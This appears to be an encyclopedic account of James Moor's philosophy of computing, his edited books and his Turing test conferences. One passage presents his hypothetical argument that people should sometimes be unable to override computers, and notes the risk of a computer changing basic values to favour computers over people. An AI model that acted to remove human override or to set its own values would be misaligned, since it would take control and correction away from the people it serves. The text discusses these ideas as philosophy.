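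Joseph Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds to computers ever acting as judges or psychiatrists. He thought that even if they sometimes reached correct decisions, they would always do so on a basis that no human being should accept. To him, computers were outsiders to human life. Moor answered that outsiders may lack information, but an informed outsider can still be competent. A visiting physician may understand an illness better than anyone in the community, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never has one. He added that a computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

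This answers the charge of incompetence well, but Weizenbaum had already allowed that the decisions might be correct. He also claimed that a machine should not judge people, and a better record would not refute that.

### The one prohibition

Moor wanted to know whether using a computer to make decisions would serve people's values, as well as whether the computer was competent. He rejected three simple rules about which decisions computers should make. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. Moor replied that a computer might save many lives by making better diagnoses than doctors who would rather do the work themselves. Another was that computers should leave a decision to people whenever people are better at it. But some jobs are so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from them is worth a few worse decisions.

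Moor thought the most reasonable rule was that people should always be able to override a computer, but he imagined a counterexample in which computers drove cars much more safely than people did and accidents soared whenever a passenger took over. In that case, he saw a strong moral argument for not letting people override the computers.

The only decisions Moor thought computers should never make were those about our basic goals and values, such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking the truth, and about the priorities among them. People judge everything else by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves. A computer free to change them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

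Moor held that people remain responsible even where computers are allowed to make decisions, because a computer is not a person and nobody can sue it. He thought people must keep asking how the computer's competence has been demonstrated and why using it is better than using a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide which patients to treat first. The program has to weigh a small chance of saving one patient's life against a good chance of relieving another's pain, so it prioritizes one of Moor's basic values over another.

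Moor described the values hidden in programs in 1985 and wrote in 1998 that values saturate our decision making, so he could not have answered that computer decisions are free of values. His best reply would be that applying priorities is different from choosing them. Samuel's program learned which features of a position to value, but the rules of checkers set the aim of winning, and people could check what the program had learned by seeing whether it won. A hospital could likewise decide how to weigh pain relief against a chance of survival, and leave a program to estimate the chances.

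This works if people can state their priorities in advance, but often they can't. No one has written down exactly how a good judge balances mercy against deterrence, so a program that sentenced offenders would have to set some of that balance itself. Moor would then have to rely on people to notice and correct bad priorities, which is a weaker protection than the prohibition he wanted.

Ess's objection is closer to those of Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. It concerns phronesis, the Greek term for practical judgment, which he understands as the ability to make judgments that fit the context and to correct them. He thinks current AI can't fully achieve this and that researchers broadly agree. But he grants Moor's main point, that the question is an empirical one to be settled as the technology develops. Moor could also ask which decisions would reveal a lack of practical judgment, since without an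 answer no evidence could count either way.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Moor later asked whether machines could themselves act ethically, a subject now called machine ethics. He distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and illustrated them in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. In Qatar, for instance, robotic camel jockeys reduced the demand for enslaved boys to ride in races. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and gives out the right amount.

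An explicit ethical agent can identify what matters ethically in many situations and work out a reasonable solution when principles conflict. Moor knew of no real machine that could do this, so he used the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, as his example. He didn't think the laws were adequate. A robot that must never let a human come to harm might interfere with any plan that involved a risk.

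A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments too, but it also has consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents. Machines were becoming more autonomous, and he thought built-in safety features would not be enough for them, while full ethical agents might never exist. He suggested that a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than people did, although it would have had to decide whom to help first. Unless people gave the robot its priorities, this seems to conflict with his 1979 view that computers should not set priorities among basic values. In his 2009 *Philosophy Now* article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor gave the growing use of drones and battlefield robots near civilians as another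 reason to aim for explicit ethical agents. He also expected that trying to program ethics would make ethical theories clearer.

Moor considered computers' lack of common sense the most serious obstacle to their making ethical decisions. Such decisions often depend on everyday knowledge, and computers worked best in well-defined areas. Computers also lacked empathy, though he thought stored information about human needs and the behaviour that reveals them might partly make up for it. No algorithm gave the right answer to every ethical question, but people make ethical decisions without one, and he saw no reason why a robot could not use a similar procedure.

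Moor was less worried about consciousness and free will, since a computer plays chess well without either. The comparison is weaker than it looks because chess has clear standards and ethics, by Moor's own account, has fuzzy ones, so nobody can establish a robot's ethical competence by counting its wins. He proposed judging the robot mainly by the justifications it gave, as he had for computers in general in 1979.

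Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, tries to adapt Moor's classification of machines for regulators in the European Union. Moor sorted machines by what they can do, but responsibility for harm also depends on who uses a system, and where. Czyszczoń therefore adds the relationships between a system and the people around it, and rates each system for complexity, autonomy and predictability. A highly autonomous and unpredictable weapon would call for the strictest oversight. The scheme has no thresholds for these ratings, so regulators could not yet apply it.

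Czyszczoń also considers most current AI to be implicit ethical agents, with safety rules fixed in advance. This describes an autopilot better than a language model, which can discuss a conflict between principles and give reasons for resolving it a certain way.

### Clouds, robots and implants

Moor returned to the question of control in his interview for SIGCAS, saying he wanted effective regulation of whoever controlled the cloud and asking what a future Hitler could achieve with that control. SIGCAS posted the undated interview under his 2003 award, but his remarks about cloud computing suggest that it took place some years later.

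As he had in 1991, he expected computers to take over more battlefield decisions, and he wanted people to keep evaluating whether the machines were competent to make them. He had made the same demand in 1979 and now applied it to weapons. He worried not only that implants could be hacked, but also that brain implants might eventually take away people's freedom.

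## What did Moor do as an editor and organiser, and with Terrell Ward Bynum?

Terrell Ward Bynum, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, edited *Metaphilosophy* for about 25 years and published Moor's 1985 paper there. He came to computer ethics through Walter Maner, whose workshop he attended in 1978. By 1979 he had developed teaching materials and a university course of his own.

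In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, Bynum (2000) recalls launching an essay competition in the journal in 1983 to generate interest in computer ethics and produce a special issue. Moor won, and his essay was the lead article in that issue, *Computers and Ethics*, in October 1985. An editor's footnote on the first page of Moor's paper confirms the prize, which is presumably what writers mean when they call the paper award-winning. Bynum also says the issue quickly outsold every other in the journal's history, but he gives no figures.

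Bruce Sesnovich (1986), an early reader from outside philosophy who worked for the computer maker Data General, also liked the issue. He reviewed it in *Computer Ethics*, written for the Boston newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. He had to read some passages several times, but he found Moor's article well written and recommended the issue as a first source for newcomers. Among the other contributors, John Snapper asked whether the law should hold a machine liable for harm, William Bechtel considered whether computers that adapt to their surroundings could bear moral responsibility, and Deborah Johnson criticised the standard arguments for owning programs.

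Bynum later directed the Research Center on Computing and Society, which his university founded in 1987. He and Maner then organised the National Conference on Computing and Values, held there in August 1991 with money from the National Science Foundation. According to Bynum's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 400 people came from 32 American states and seven other countries. Over the next two years, hundreds of colleges and universities received monographs, video programmes and a bibliography from the conference. In 1995 he and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in England started the ETHICOMP conferences.

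### The two books

Bynum and Moor each chaired the American Philosophical Association's committee on philosophy and computing. A library record for their first book, *The Digital Phoenix*, lists the committee as a third author.

In that book, Bynum and Moor (1998) set out to show that computers were changing basic philosophical concepts such as mind, knowledge, logic, truth and creativity. It has 26 essays, 17 on philosophical problems and nine on the working life of philosophers, including teaching on the web. A revised edition followed in 2000.

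Gert-Jan Lokhorst (1999) describes the essays in a review also titled *The Digital Phoenix*. The philosopher John Pollock was writing a theory of rationality as a computer program called OSCAR. Human reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can lead people to withdraw a belief they had good reason to hold. Pollock wanted exact rules for when they should. He used a program because it tests whether the theory works at all, forces the theorist to supply the details, and reveals consequences in complicated cases that nobody could work out unaided. Henry Kyburg disagreed with Pollock's theory but shared his view that computers give philosophers a kind of laboratory.

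Moor's own chapter discussed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation, and the chess computer Deep Blue's games against Garry Kasparov. Lokhorst thought both showed how different artificial intelligence still was from human intelligence.

Lokhorst thought the editors had done a fine job, but he found a mistake in their introduction. They wrote that, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer) can compute whatever is computable. The thesis covers only what a person could compute with pencil and paper by following instructions mechanically. The mistake matters in this book because Selmer Bringsjord argued in a later chapter that people are more powerful than any Turing machine, and the editors' wording would rule out any computing device with such power.

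Lokhorst also wished that the book had included someone unhappy with the influence of computers on philosophy. Hubert Dreyfus contributed a chapter, but he criticised artificial intelligence instead. Lokhorst supplied some of the missing dissent himself by doubting that a philosophy department devoted to computing would produce anything as original as Arthur Prior's tense logic. Prior invented this logic of past and future in the 1950s because he loved ancient and medieval logic and was concerned about free will. Computer scientists later used it to reason about programs that run at the same time. Prior's case shows that philosophers can help computer science without thinking about computers, but it isn't evidence that thinking about computers makes them less original.

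The second book, *CyberPhilosophy* (2002), has 16 new articles under the headings of minds, agency, reality, communication and ethics. It drops the separate part on the profession, though one article covers the use of Lego robots in teaching and another covers the online Stanford encyclopedia. It fills two gaps that Lokhorst had complained about. Patrick Grim wrote on philosophical modelling with computers, and Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Moor had told Lokhorst that he was already working on a successor, so Moor may have planned these topics before he saw the review.

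Ethics took up only a small part of both books. Moor and Bynum argued to philosophers in general that computing also belonged in the theory of knowledge, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind.

### Bynum's use of Moor's ideas

In 2006 Bynum published a theory he called Flourishing Ethics, which built on Moor's work. He describes it as a combination of ideas from Aristotle, Norbert Wiener, Moor and Luciano Floridi. In Bynum's account, Wiener thought that the purpose of human life is for people to make full use of their natural capacity to learn and process information, and that they can do this only in a society with freedom, equality and goodwill.

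Moor's core values fit well into such a theory, since people need life, security, knowledge and the rest to flourish. The theory could also help where Moor's argument from survival is weak, because someone who starts from human flourishing has a direct reason to object to a slave society, even one that survives.

Bynum also took the word "policies" from Moor and used it for all the laws, rules and practices that already guide people in a society. He and Petra Schubert called these the "received policy cluster". In this method, someone with a new problem first clears up any vague or ambiguous ideas, then tries the existing policies, and turns to the purpose of human life and principles of justice only if those policies are not enough. Bynum thinks any adult who gets on well in a reasonably just society can do this, with or without training in philosophy.

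Bynum's method puts more weight than Moor did on existing rules. Moor was mainly interested in cases those rules didn't cover. The method is easier for a working programmer or manager to follow, but it depends on the society already being fairly just.

### *Minds and Machines* and other posts

According to Dartmouth, Moor was editor in chief of *Minds and Machines*, a journal of artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science, from 2001 to 2010. The publisher's note on him for *CyberPhilosophy* lists him as co-editor in 2002, so he may have shared the work at first. He also edited special issues of *Ethics and Information Technology* and sat on its editorial board.

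In 2001, Moor published a paper in the journal he ran, defending the usual reading of Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being. In a rival reading, the machine takes the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman. The journal then printed a reply from a philosopher who thought this second test was better, whatever Turing had intended.

Moor was president of the Society for Machines and Mentality from 2001 to 2003 and of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology from 2004 to 2008. In 2013 he led the Northern New England Philosophical Association. He also worked on public policy, serving on the National Academies committee on military technologies from 2010 to 2014. He had been writing about computerized weapons since the 1980s.

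### The Turing test at Dartmouth

Moor also led a series of conferences at Dartmouth. The college's list starts with the third annual International Conference on Computers and Philosophy, in 1988. In 2000 he organised a conference on the future of the Turing test. He had been writing about the test since his 1976 article "An Analysis of Turing's Test", which is listed in philosophie.ch's *James H. Moor*.

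In Turing's test, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many readers have taken this as an operational definition, on which thinking means doing well in the test. Moor thought it was better treated as an inductive test. A machine that did well would give us good evidence that it could think, just as other people's behaviour gives us evidence that they can. We could withdraw that conclusion in light of new evidence, for example if someone opened the machine and found only an enormous table of prepared replies. On the operational definition, the machine would still count as thinking.

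The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats Moor's view as one of three main answers to the question of why Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with a game. The behaviourist answer is that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. A third answer is that whether a machine thinks depends on how people react to it in the game.

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Moor's reading leaves out part of what Turing was doing, because Turing cared about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. Even if this objection to Moor's interpretation is right, people can still use the test as Moor recommended.

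The date of the 2000 conference matched a prediction Turing made in 1950. He said that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. A machine therefore had to fool the questioner only about three times in ten. Dartmouth's obituary of Moor wrongly dates the prediction to 1930 and has the machines passing as human at least 70 per cent of the time.

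Moor brought the Loebner contest to Dartmouth as part of the conference. Six programs and four people took part, according to *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. Judges talked with each contestant for about 15 minutes and ranked all ten from most to least human. They were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after 15. One of their best questions was what the letter M looks like upside down.

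Samuel Levey, a philosopher at Dartmouth, was one of the human contestants and had promised Moor that they would "grind the machines into the pavement". The humans won, but three of the four struck at least one judge as a machine. Some of the judges' errors therefore came from suspicion of humans rather than from how convincing the programs were.

The winning program, Alice, came from Richard Wallace of San Francisco. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) explains that Alice compared what someone typed with a long list and picked a prepared reply. It had no store of knowledge and did not remember earlier parts of the conversation.

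Moor (2001) concluded in *The status and future of the Turing test* that the contest had disconfirmed Turing's prediction. Six weak programs could not establish this alone, since Turing had predicted what programmers would be able to do, and better programmers might have stayed away. Daniel Dennett, who had once chaired the prize committee, told Salon that better programmers had good reason to stay away. A laboratory that had spent years on language comprehension would not enter a contest that a hobbyist could win with simple tricks. But Moor also pointed out that there was no serious contender in sight anywhere in artificial intelligence, which makes his conclusion much more secure.

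Moor did not think the failure made the test useless. He accepted that many artificial intelligence researchers worked on things unrelated to conversation and had little use for the test. But he asked how we could deny that a computer had at least some intelligence if it could talk with us as well as Deep Blue played chess and we had no reason to suspect trickery.

Moor told the student newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled anyone in five minutes of conversation. Language models now converse fluently for much longer, so the main question is whether they meet his condition about trickery. Alice's prepared replies were clearly trickery. It is harder to say whether a system that learned from vast amounts of human writing is imitating thought or thinking, but Moor's reading at least lets us consider evidence about its inner workings.

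### Later meetings and books

In 2003 Moor edited *The Turing Test: The Elusive Standard of Artificial Intelligence*, and ten years later he wrote with Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah about practical trials of the test. In 2006 he led a workshop at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of artificial intelligence. Researchers date the field's beginning to a summer project at the college in 1956.

A conference on nanotechnology and human enhancement followed in 2007. That year Moor also published *Nanoethics*, a collection on the ethics of nanotechnology that he edited with Fritz Allhoff, Patrick Lin and John Weckert. The four also worked together on a technology-ethics grant from the National Science Foundation. In the comments on Daily Nous, Lin recalls that he was "a literal nobody" who had been working in Silicon Valley when Moor took him on as a postdoctoral researcher for the project, which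 he says brought him back into academic life. Allhoff remembers that the book did better than he had expected.

Moor's last edited volume of this kind was *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which he edited with Amnon Eden, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. It assesses the idea that machines may one day surpass human intelligence and set off extremely rapid change. Moor had mentored Steinhart since the 1990s and had already published an essay of his in *The Digital Phoenix*. Lokhorst thought the essay contradicted itself, so Moor was evidently willing to support people whose ideas were still rough.

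### Between philosophy and computer science

Catherine Womack met Moor in the early 1990s at a Computing and Philosophy conference, where she was giving a talk as a graduate student. He complimented her on the talk, asked what else she worked on and invited her to speak at Dartmouth. In his 2025 tribute, Charles Ess remembers the early conferences in this series as one of the places where a very small group of philosophers and computer scientists gradually came together.

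Ess thinks this work took courage as well as patience. Philosophers who work in another discipline make beginners' mistakes in front of experts, and their own colleagues may stop regarding them as real philosophers. He credits Moor with showing others how to do it through his modesty, humour and curiosity about their work. Vincent Müller remembers Moor for pursuing subjects that were unpopular at the time.

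These are the recollections of friends, mostly philosophers, but Moor had admirers among computer scientists too. Frances Grodzinsky and Keith Miller contributed *A Remembrance of Jim Moor by Two Computer Scientists* to the 2025 tributes, according to researchr.
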